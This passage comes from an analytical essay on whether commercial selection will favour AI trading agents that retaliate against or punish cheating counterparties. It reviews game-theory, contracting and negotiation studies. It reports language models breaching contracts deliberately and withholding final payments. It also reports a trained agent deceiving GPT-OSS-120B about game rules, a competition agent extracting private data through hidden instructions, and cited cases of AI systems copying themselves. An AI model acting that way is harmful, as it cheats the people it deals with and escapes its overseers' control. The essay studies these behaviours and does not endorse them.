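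If two CAPRI agents have the same accident in the fifth round, the one that erred gets 5 points in that round and 0 in the next, while the other gets 0 and then 5. From the seventh round, they are back to 3 points each. Over ten rounds, they get 29 points each, compared with 27 each for two tit-for-tat agents. If the agent that erred had kept defecting, the other would have defected too. CAPRI's long-run average never falls below its opponent's.

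The punishment in CAPRI's third rule is a defection against a player who is cooperating, so it earns the punisher 5 points and makes up for the earlier loss. A retailer's agent could similarly deduct a missed delivery from its next payment and then return to normal terms. This is retaliation, since it lowers the supplier's payoff, but it isn't costly punishment. The case for self-protection therefore allows plenty of retaliation, as long as retaliating doesn't leave the agent worse off.

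Murase and Baek then simulated populations in which players copied others who earned more. CAPRI became by far the most common strategy at nearly all the population sizes, error rates and payoffs they tried, although most of its competitors reacted only to the last move. They also proved that no other strategy can replace a friendly rival more often than it would by chance. The owner of a friendly rival can publish its rules, because nobody can use them to exploit it.

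CAPRI itself is unlikely to take over a market. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all the environments they tried (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024). The winners tended to be cooperative, reciprocal, adaptable and "slightly envious" (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, 2025).

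### "Winners don't punish"

Players in these tournaments and simulations could only cooperate or defect, so the results can't show how costly punishment would have done. Dreber, Rand and colleagues tested it directly in *Winners don't punish*. They had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in anonymous pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the other player 2 units in one version and 3 in another. Defecting gained 1 unit and took 1 from the other player. Some groups could also pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. Compared with defecting, punishing left the punisher 2 units worse off that round and the other player 3 units worse off.

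The option to punish raised cooperation from 21.2% to 52.4% of decisions in the first version and from 43.0% to 59.7% in the second. But average payoffs did not change significantly, because the cost of punishing and being punished offset the gains from cooperation.

People who punished more earned less. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished. They might have been lucky to meet cooperative partners, so Dreber and colleagues looked at what people did right after a partner defected. High earners usually defected in return, and low earners were more likely to punish. Punishment usually failed to restore cooperation and sometimes led the other player to punish back.

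Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested whether the result depended on players being equally strong by pairing strong players with weak ones. They again found no benefit from punishing. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and in some circumstances punishment made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

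### Leaving for another partner

The players in Dreber and colleagues' experiment had to stay with their partner until the game ended. A trading agent can often leave. In the optional prisoner's dilemma described earlier, leaving earns it 2 points a round, compared with 1 from mutual defection. Leaving also avoids feuds, because the former partner can't retaliate against an agent that has left.

Customers who leave a cheat limit their own losses but may not deter the cheat. Suppose a dishonest seller takes 5 points from a new customer, loses that customer, and earns 2 points in every round it spends looking for another. If it spends one round looking, it averages 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 it would get from honest dealing. Cheating earns less than honest dealing only if each search takes more than two rounds. In a large online market with anonymous accounts, a cheat may always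 find a new customer immediately. Customers would then need a record of its past conduct to avoid it from the start.

The retailer also has to be able to leave at a reasonable price. If only one supplier makes the packaging, leaving means going without. Even if several do, the retailer may have spent, say, $20,000 on printing plates that fit only one supplier's machines. That supplier can then add almost $20,000 in surcharges before switching and buying new plates becomes cheaper. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The retailer could protect itself beforehand by making the supplier pay for the plates, but once it has bought them, it can't credibly threaten to leave over a $5,000 surcharge.

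Costly punishment looks most useful here. If the supplier believes that the retailer's agent will spend $2,000 on a complaint that costs the supplier $10,000, it no longer expects to profit from a $5,000 surcharge.

### The reply from the case for punishment

Someone who expects markets to favour punishment could object that these experiments removed its main advantage, a reputation for punishing. Dreber and colleagues' players were anonymous and changed partners at random, so a player who paid to punish couldn't carry a reputation for it into the next game. In the models where punishers do well, counterparties know or can estimate how likely an agent is to punish, and they behave better as a result. An experiment without such reputations mostly measures what punishing costs after deterrence has failed. Dreber and colleagues think reputation matters in most of life, but their design let players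 build one only with their current partner.

*When Punishment Pays* raises a different objection. In a two-player game, defecting already punishes the right person, so a punishment that requires a greater sacrifice from the punisher adds little. In a larger group, defecting also hurts players who cooperated. Suppose five firms share the cost of a warehouse and one stops paying. If the other four pay less in response, they hurt each other as well as the offender, whereas they can aim a fine or a complaint at the firm that stopped paying.

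The evidence on groups is mixed. Dreber and colleagues noted that in most earlier group experiments punishment lowered average payoffs or left them unchanged, and that only one had found an increase. They accepted that punishment might do better in longer games. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* cites research in which it did raise average profits over many rounds. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, used the same five rules to construct a friendly-rival strategy for groups. It requires a record of the last 2n − 1 rounds in a group of n, so the five firms would need records of nine rounds, which would be hard for people to remember but easy for software.

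A purchase usually involves two parties, so the objection about groups matters less for trading agents than the objection about reputation. Even a group that gains from punishment may not select for it, because members who leave the punishing to others share the benefit without the burden.

### Contracts between language models

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test of how current language models behave when a counterparty breaks a deal. The test is based on a definition of a good contractor, the rational conditional complier. Until it sees a breach, this agent does whatever earns it most while keeping to the contract with high probability. After that, it does whatever earns it most against an exploiter, meaning an agent that ignores the contract whenever doing so earns it more. The best response in this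 game is to stop paying or delivering, so the conditional complier protects itself by withdrawing.

The game lasts eleven weeks and has a customer and a supplier, such as a caterer. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and in the five weeks between them the supplier buys ingredients and delivers meals. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, some orders arrive short and stock spoils, and only the supplier can see this. The two sides cannot talk or renegotiate once the contract has started.

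Sajja and colleagues told Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol to maximise their own payoff, and had them carry out 180 prepared contracts in each role against programmed counterparties. The table gives the share of games in which each model broke the contract first against a conditional complier, and the share in which it stopped complying after an exploiter broke the contract.

| | Breached first, as customer | Breached first, as supplier | Responded to a breach, as customer | Responded to a breach, as supplier |
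|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% | 89.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% | 100% | 100% |

The models cheated cooperative counterparties in 16% to 90% of games, but they seldom let anyone keep cheating them. A language model used to analyse the reasoning behind the breaches classified about 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. Many of the suppliers' other breaches came from bad planning. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the breaches.

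When a supplier never delivers, withdrawal prevents more than half of the customer's loss. Of two customers that each start with $200, one that keeps paying ends with about $55 on average, and a conditional complier ends with about $144. The conditional complier can't recover what it paid before the first missed delivery. Being ready to withdraw costs nothing when the supplier cooperates, since the two customers then do almost equally well (343.8 for the conditional complier and 343.0 for the one that always pays, counting the value of the meals). Some models were slow to react. As a supplier facing a customer that never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost almost $20 on average before it stopped, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

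Withdrawal doesn't protect a supplier from a customer who cheats at the end. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited until it had received all the meals and then withheld the final payment. The supplier had nothing left to withhold, just as a player can't respond to a defection in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average payoff to 366, about 6% more than the conditional complier got in the same role. A supplier could avoid this by asking for payment in advance, but then the customer would have to trust the supplier. Even after the last delivery, the supplier could still file a complaint or sue.

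Sajja and colleagues also tested prompts that told the model to avoid breaching first, and others that told it that it was in a repeated game and that a breach might cost it future contracts with the same counterparty. Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, and the models' payoffs fell too. The second instruction mentions only the loss of future business, so the prospect of withdrawal deterred these models somewhat. ContractSim has no move for costly punishment, so its results don't show whether a threat to punish would have deterred more breaches or whether the models would have accepted a lower payoff to carry one out.

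### Training agents to resist exploitation

The models in ContractSim defended themselves without special training, but further training can make agents either easier or harder to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) began with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and its weights are adjusted to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Several small models were fairly cooperative at first in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but training made all of them defect. Each agent's training treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, and defecting against a fixed opponent always earns more in the current round.

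They also designed a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players receive private rock-paper-scissors hands. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then simultaneously say how many coins they want. Players average 50 points a round if they are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if they are greedy and both demand everything. Ordinary training again produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B often gave up its coins.

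Their remedy was Advantage Alignment, an existing algorithm that they adapted to language models. The "advantage" of an action is how much better a player did after taking it than in comparable games. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

own advantage + βγ × (other player's advantage) × (sum of own earlier advantages),

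where β sets the strength of the added term and γ, a number slightly below 1, also gives more weight to recent rounds in the sum. If the agent has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that help the other player. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the other player. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate, which gives a counterparty that is also learning a reason to treat it well. Training requires access to both players' rewards, but the finished agent doesn't.

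In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and against a permanent defector they lost little more than the first round. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 points with each other. Against greedy agents they scored 26.2 points, while the greedy agents scored 30.0. Agents trained only to maximise the two players' joint reward did worse against greedy agents, scoring 17.5 while the greedy agents scored 50.6. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to beat a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new agents learned to cooperate with it because no other strategy scored higher.

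This is good evidence that an agent can be both cooperative and hard to exploit, but the method wasn't reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from another family broke down. The models were small and are now old. The successful agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, averaging 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1.

It is less clear that Advantage Alignment favours self-protection over punishment. Suppose an agent's earlier advantages add up to −2 because its partner has been cheating it. It now takes an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and −3 for its partner. Ordinary training would make that action less likely. With β at 1 and γ at 0.9, Advantage Alignment gives it a weight of −1 + 0.9 × (−3) × (−2) = 4.4 and makes it more likely, even though it punishes the partner by harming both agents. None of the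 three games that Piche and colleagues used had a separate move for this kind of punishment, so they couldn't observe whether agents would learn it. They did find that when β was too large, agents could increase the added term by taking actions that were bad for themselves, so they kept β as low as they could.

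## The case that developers and buyers will decide

Piche and colleagues adjusted their training when it taught agents to hurt themselves. Some people think similar choices by developers and buyers will decide which agents spread in the wider market. Developers choose which models to release, can retrain or withdraw the ones that misbehave, and answer to customers, regulators and courts. Buyers choose from what is on sale. On this view, agents that punish will spread only if people want them, however profitable punishing might be.

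### Breeding and blind selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with animal breeding in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), a reply to Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI agents selfish.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but those conditions can be met whether or not anyone chooses what survives. They think Hendrycks starts from this broad definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Blind selection tends to make animals selfish, since an animal that looks after itself usually leaves more offspring. Breeders can select for the opposite, and many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

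Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. AI systems are domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop, release and copy. An AI that copied itself from computer to computer without supervision, like a virus, would be feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among feral systems could be very dangerous.

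This control could weaken if AI systems come to design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers that stage, when a system's traits would depend partly on how well earlier systems designed and spread their descendants. Boudry and Friederich argue that such systems would probably plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. In that case, though, the AI systems would do the planning instead of developers and buyers.

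For now, software developers, unlike dog breeders, can foresee some effects of a change, make large changes at once, and borrow from unrelated products. A vendor can therefore copy a rival agent's price forecasting but leave out its complaints to the marketplace, even if those complaints helped the rival succeed.

Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, because armies may want lethal systems, just as some people breed fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich's argument is about selfishness and dominance, and it doesn't settle whether firms will want agents that punish.

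### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. According to the abstract, ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is Boudry's longer version of a reply that PNAS published as *Domesticated, not feral*.

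Both sides think blind selection would be dangerous, and both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes. But they disagree with Boudry about whether breeders can keep that control and how close AI is to escaping it.

Animal breeders mostly selected for traits, such as fur colour or milk, that didn't affect whether people could control the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that chess programs now far outplay every human and are no harder to control. The comparison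 is weak for trading agents, since a chess program can only make chess moves, while a trading agent can write to suppliers and spend money. But it supports the narrower point that a more capable agent would know more ways to hurt a supplier without necessarily being more inclined to use them.

The two sides also disagree about whether selection still counts as breeding when nobody is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, and may reverse what the developer selected for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that breeders with different tastes make AIs less likely to all end up alike. Boudry grants that some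 users will select for harmful traits, but blames the users' aims, as one would blame tobacco companies for making cigarettes addictive.

For retaliation, this disagreement is largely about words. If thousands of purchasing managers each keep the agent whose complaints frighten suppliers into honesty, retaliation spreads, whether or not we call the managers breeders. Boudry's point about variety is more substantial, but it depends on buyers wanting different things, as dog owners did. Firms that buy trading agents mostly want profit, which could lead them all to favour the same kind of agent.

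Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, added that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. They did, but a dog with a rare bad temper is a danger to one household, while every copy of an agent has the same fault. Suppose an agent files a pointless complaint in one deal out of 1,000. A buyer who tries it on 100 deals has about a 90% chance of seeing none. If the buyer then uses it for 10,000 deals a month, it will file about ten a month.

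Müller and colleagues also warned that deception gives AI systems leverage over people. Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That reasoning doesn't hold for trading agents under commercial selection. If bluffing or punishing gets an agent better prices, users will keep and copy its setup, whether or not the agent has a motive of its own.

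Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security holes to do so. They argue that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying precautions when the harm could be irreversible. Boudry replies that this ignores what people lose by giving up useful technology, and that today's systems have evolved only under human control. Retaliation could spread in either case, because commercial selection only requires people to copy setups.

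Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how evolvable a system is. Regulators would check whether it can copy itself, pass on its prompts or tools, vary them, and act on outside systems, and whether it faces selection, including by market performance. A trading agent that relies on people to copy it could still have all the other properties.

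### Harm without selfishness

In a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject the idea that selfishness is what makes evolving AI dangerous. If they are right, developers can't make selection harmless just by breeding unselfish agents. For example, an agent that spends $2,000 on a useless complaint because it follows a flat rule to retaliate isn't selfish in any ordinary sense, so selecting against selfishness might not eliminate such agents.

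In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed how selection can change a trait that nobody selected for. The paper lists Ramsey and Tao among those warning of uncontrolled AI evolution. The researchers simulated markets of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 in each of 25 rounds for answering an arithmetic problem, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's instructions.

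In the market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in round 5, while one that used 160 lasted until round 17. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" therefore spread, and agents that didn't write out their working got more sums wrong. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, accuracy ended at 67%, so rewriting the instructions doesn't alone explain the fall.

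The agents didn't trade with each other and never learned the rules of their market, so the experiment can't show whether a market would favour retaliation. But it weakens the assumption that buyers get only the traits they choose. Buyers who choose the cheapest agents may get ones that save tokens by not reading the contract. Such an agent might contest every extra charge or pay them all, and it is hard to predict which.

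A supporter of the breeding view could reply that real buyers would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that poor agents are less likely to succeed where users check the work, but note that users often can't or don't check it. Bargaining is hard to check because users rarely see the deal another agent would have got. People in experiments have failed to notice worse deals.

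### Would a firm want an agent that starts disputes?

A reputation for punishing exploitation benefits a firm gradually, through better treatment in later deals. But retaliating harms the firm immediately, and any complaint about it will name the firm. The harm is greatest when the agent accuses the wrong party.

Suppose the retailer's agent makes 1,000 deals and the supplier cheats in 20 of them. The agent recognises nine cheats in ten, and mistakes one honest supplier in 20 for a cheat. It will file 18 justified complaints and 49 unjustified ones. At $2,000 each, the 67 complaints cost $134,000. Each wrongly accused supplier loses $10,000, so the retailer could owe another $490,000 if courts held it responsible. A more cautious agent might recognise only seven cheats in ten and wrongly accuse one honest supplier in 200. It would file 14 justified complaints and about five unjustified ones.

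Most counterparties in this example are honest, so even a fairly accurate agent would punish mostly innocent firms. Moving an order by mistake also harms an honest supplier, but it usually costs the supplier less and involves no public accusation. Liability should therefore discourage costly punishment more than defensive withdrawal. A compliance department would probably approve a rule about when to stop ordering more readily than an open-ended power to punish.

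Another reason for a developer to prefer mild agents is that it may have customers on both sides of a deal. In the earlier example of insistent and flexible agents, the first buyer to use an insistent agent gains, but everyone earns less once such agents are common. A developer that supplied the whole market would therefore want no insistent agents in it.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a risky technology safer. Passengers want safe flights, and an airline that neglects safety risks damage to its reputation and costly legal settlements. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers choose the airline and risk dying in a crash themselves. A supplier doesn't choose the retailer's agent, so the retailer's concern for its own safety won't protect the supplier.

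Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since an accident can harm people who had no say in the reactor's design. Boudry and Friederich describe decades of rising nuclear safety standards, which some analysts now consider excessive. They concede that regulating AI will be harder. Reactors fail in specific ways engineers understand, such as losing coolant, while general-purpose AI can go wrong in many ways nobody has identified yet.

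Many buyers may not consider retaliation. In a mostly honest market, responding to cheats adds so little to an agent's earnings that a small difference in subscription price could outweigh it. An agent's capability can also matter more than its toughness. The French technology site Clubic reports that when Anthropic's employees traded books through agents, a stronger model raised the agents' scores six times as much as an instruction to be ruthless did.

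### Anthropic's negotiation standards

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. Anthropic wanted to know how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report. The company was considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". It had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

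Agents have reason to be suspicious. In an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations, one of the most effective agents got opponents to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages, according to Clubic. But suspicion also leads to false accusations, like the 49 unjustified complaints above. When a developer sets how suspicious its model is, that setting applies to all its customers at once.

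Clubic compares the signed document to a mandate in French law, under which a representative can't exceed the powers the principal has granted. French law doesn't treat an AI agent as such a representative, but under a similar rule, the retailer's agent would have no authority to spend $2,000 on a complaint just because it was authorised to buy packaging, unless the retailer had said so.

Regular check-ins would also weaken commitment, since a counterparty could expect the retailer to accept a low offer that its agent would have rejected. A signed mandate could strengthen commitment if it forbade the agent to accept low offers and the counterparty could read it.

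The reports show that Anthropic, a major developer, treats its agents' conduct in negotiations as something to design. However, they describe consultations rather than rules Anthropic has adopted, and they don't mention punishment.

### When buyers want a guard dog

Boudry and Friederich's example of fighting dogs also supports a reply to their argument. Breeders produced those dogs for owners who wanted aggression towards other animals or strangers, but not towards themselves. A firm that bargains hard might want the same from a trading agent. If punishing suppliers is profitable, vendors will have a reason to sell agents that punish suppliers but still obey their principals.

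Obedience may help retaliation spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than dominant. But a submissive agent will carry out its principal's instruction to punish more reliably than one with scruples. The paper also warns that sycophantic AI reinforces people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions. If a purchasing manager wrongly suspects a supplier of cheating, a sycophantic agent could agree and file the complaint.

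Users can also change much of an agent's setup without the developer. The retailer can add a line to its agent's instructions about reporting every breach, and share that line with other retailers. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for this and cut off access, but it can't recall an open-weight model that the retailer has already downloaded. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents should release only variants that someone can revoke, but this would require control over every copy.

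A developer could train its models to refuse instructions to punish. But an instruction to report breaches is legitimate and often useful, even though it also produces the pointless complaint to a supplier that is about to close. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning that selection favours whatever escapes imperfect control also applies here. If a model refuses to "punish" suppliers but agrees to "contest every charge", users who want a tough agent will copy the second wording.

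The breeding view is hard to test if its supporters can say that buyers got what they wanted whether retaliation spreads or dies out. It makes a distinctive prediction only where developers forbid behaviour that would be profitable. If a developer bans punishment, agents on its servers should stay mild while open-weight agents in the same trade become harsher. If both became harsher at the same rate, developers would have less control than this view assumes.

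## Do tougher agents earn more, and do their users notice?

Whoever controls the market, commercial selection will spread retaliation only if retaliating agents earn more for their principals than other agents do, and if enough principals notice and act on it. Several experiments bear on these conditions, but most of them measure toughness rather than retaliation. A tough agent presses for good terms however its counterparty behaves, for example by opening with an insultingly low offer to an honest seller. A retaliating agent may be pleasant until someone cheats it, and one that follows CAPRI's rules retaliates without being tough.

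### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held an online competition for negotiating agents, modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. Entrants wrote their agents' instructions, and every agent ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so consistent differences in the results came from the instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reported on 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the version later published in PNAS covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

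Entrants could test their instructions on practice cases, such as the sale of a used lamp, and revise them. In the final, every agent negotiated with every other agent over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. In the chair sale, one side's gain was the other's loss. The tenancy and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions, as when a tenant accepts a longer lease in return for lower rent.

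Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents closed more deals, and in the tenancy and job cases this earned them more points overall, even though they got less from the deals they closed. Dominant agents got more from the deals they closed.

In an invented example of this trade-off, a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gets 45 units from each deal, while a dominant agent closes 70% and gets 55. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 40.5 units and the dominant one 38.5. But if the principal can get 20 units from another supplier when a negotiation fails, the dominant agent earns more, averaging 44.5 units to the warm agent's 42.5. The two earn the same when the fallback is worth 10 units. A better fallback therefore makes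 toughness more profitable, as well as making an agent harder to exploit.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold or disrespectful. The same manner might therefore lose deals for a small retailer's agent but not for a large retailer's.

Warmth wasn't randomly assigned, so some of its apparent benefit may have come from better instructions written by the people who asked for a friendly tone. Warmth also wasn't enough unless the agent insisted somewhat on its own interests. The overall winner worked through its goals, trade-offs and possible concessions before making any offers.

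The competition tested toughness. Its agents could retaliate in the broad sense by walking away from a greedy offer, since the greedy side then lost the deal too. But the researchers compared agents by their general manner, not by how they responded to greedy offers, and a warm agent could still refuse everything below a fixed limit. Each negotiation also ended with a deal or an impasse, so nobody could break the terms afterwards, and a refusal could not get an agent better treatment in a later deal. Agents therefore could not build a reputation for refusing, which is the main source of profit in the case for punishment.

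The hidden instructions described earlier, which one agent used to extract private information, do count as exploitation. But an agent can defend itself by ignoring them, without giving anything up or retaliating. For this kind of cheating, the case for self-protection looks much stronger than the case for punishment.

### Aggressive instructions in Anthropic's markets

The MIT agents haggled over imaginary chairs, whereas Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave, and Anthropic turned their answers into instructions for the agents. The agents then advertised and haggled on the company's messaging system for a week, and nobody could step in or approve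 a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. The employees exchanged goods based on only one copy, in which their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Every agent in that copy and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two copies, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, rather than Opus.

Some employees asked for a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues, while others wanted one that bargained hard and opened with low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, and buyers who gave them didn't pay less. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. The rest was not statistically significant.

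The choice of model mattered more. In the mixed markets, employees with Opus completed about two more deals than employees with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer.

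Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the employees chose their own bargaining styles, so the evidence about models is stronger than the evidence about aggression. With only 69 people, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit from aggressive instructions. It again tested toughness rather than retaliation. The agents had few occasions to retaliate, because the traders were colleagues who met to hand over the goods, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

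A sequel gave a similar result under tighter control. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, which gave Anthropic a way to score the agents. The company then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again the model made more difference to an agent's results than the instructions did. (This is the experiment behind Clubic's six-to-one comparison.)

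Anthropic reports that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Agents correctly picked which of two books their principal would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A vendor would probably improve such an agent more by having it interview its principal for longer than by giving it a harsher tone. But each person had only one used book at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence about markets where a counterparty can gain $5,000 by breaking a contract.

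### Retaliators against cheats

Repeated games are a closer test of retaliation, because agents can respond to a counterparty's earlier moves. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier. The strategies were aggressive, cooperative or neutral, with 25 of each. GPT-4o then turned the descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

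The labels are a little misleading. The "aggressive" strategies typically defected in the first round, before anyone had provoked them. The "cooperative" and "neutral" ones mostly began by cooperating and then played something close to tit-for-tat, so they retaliated when the aggressive agents cheated.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's strategies earned these average points per round:

| Opponent | Aggressive strategies earn | Cooperative strategies earn | Neutral strategies earn |
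|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive agent outscores every cooperative agent it meets, by 2.09 to 1.55, but earns much less than cooperative agents earn from each other. Whether aggression pays depends on how common it is. In a market of twelve with four agents of each type, by these figures, an aggressive agent averages 2.08 points and the others about 2.47. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other type, all agents average 1.94. If one more agent turns aggressive, the aggressive agents average more than the others, 1.90 to 1.81. Beyond that point aggression sustains itself, because aggressive agents do better against each other than retaliators do against them.

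Willis and colleagues simulated selection in markets of this size. In each step, all twelve agents played each other, and the program then replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of another. An agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its total payoff. The simulation ended when only one type remained. If all types earned the same, each type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so aggressive agents would take over a third of the time from a balanced start and two thirds of the time from a start with eight aggressive agents.

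The table shows how often aggressive agents took over in 100 simulations of each kind with GPT-4o's strategies. In half the simulations, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake.

| How GPT-4o wrote the strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive, no errors | 4 of 12 aggressive, errors | 8 of 12 aggressive, no errors | 8 of 12 aggressive, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
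| Prompt to criticise and revise its own draft | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Prompt about a real-world situation | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |

The 66% in the first row is what chance alone would give, because all the types earn the same when exactly eight of the twelve agents are aggressive. Elsewhere the retaliators had the advantage, but they didn't always win. In the second row, aggressive strategies earned less than the others against every type of opponent, yet still took over in about half of the markets where they began as the majority. In a small market, chance variation can preserve a type that selection works against.

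Errors made aggressive takeovers more common in five of the six comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because an accidental defection looks like a deliberate one, which makes the case for retaliating less clear and lets mild aggression go unpunished. I expect a simpler effect explains much of the increase.

Errors bring the payoffs of the different types closer together, so selection weakens and outcomes depend more on chance. With the self-criticism prompt, for example, an aggressive agent earned 0.42 points less against a cooperative agent than another cooperative agent would have, and errors cut that difference to 0.14. Even with errors, aggressive agents in every row took over less often than expected from their starting share.

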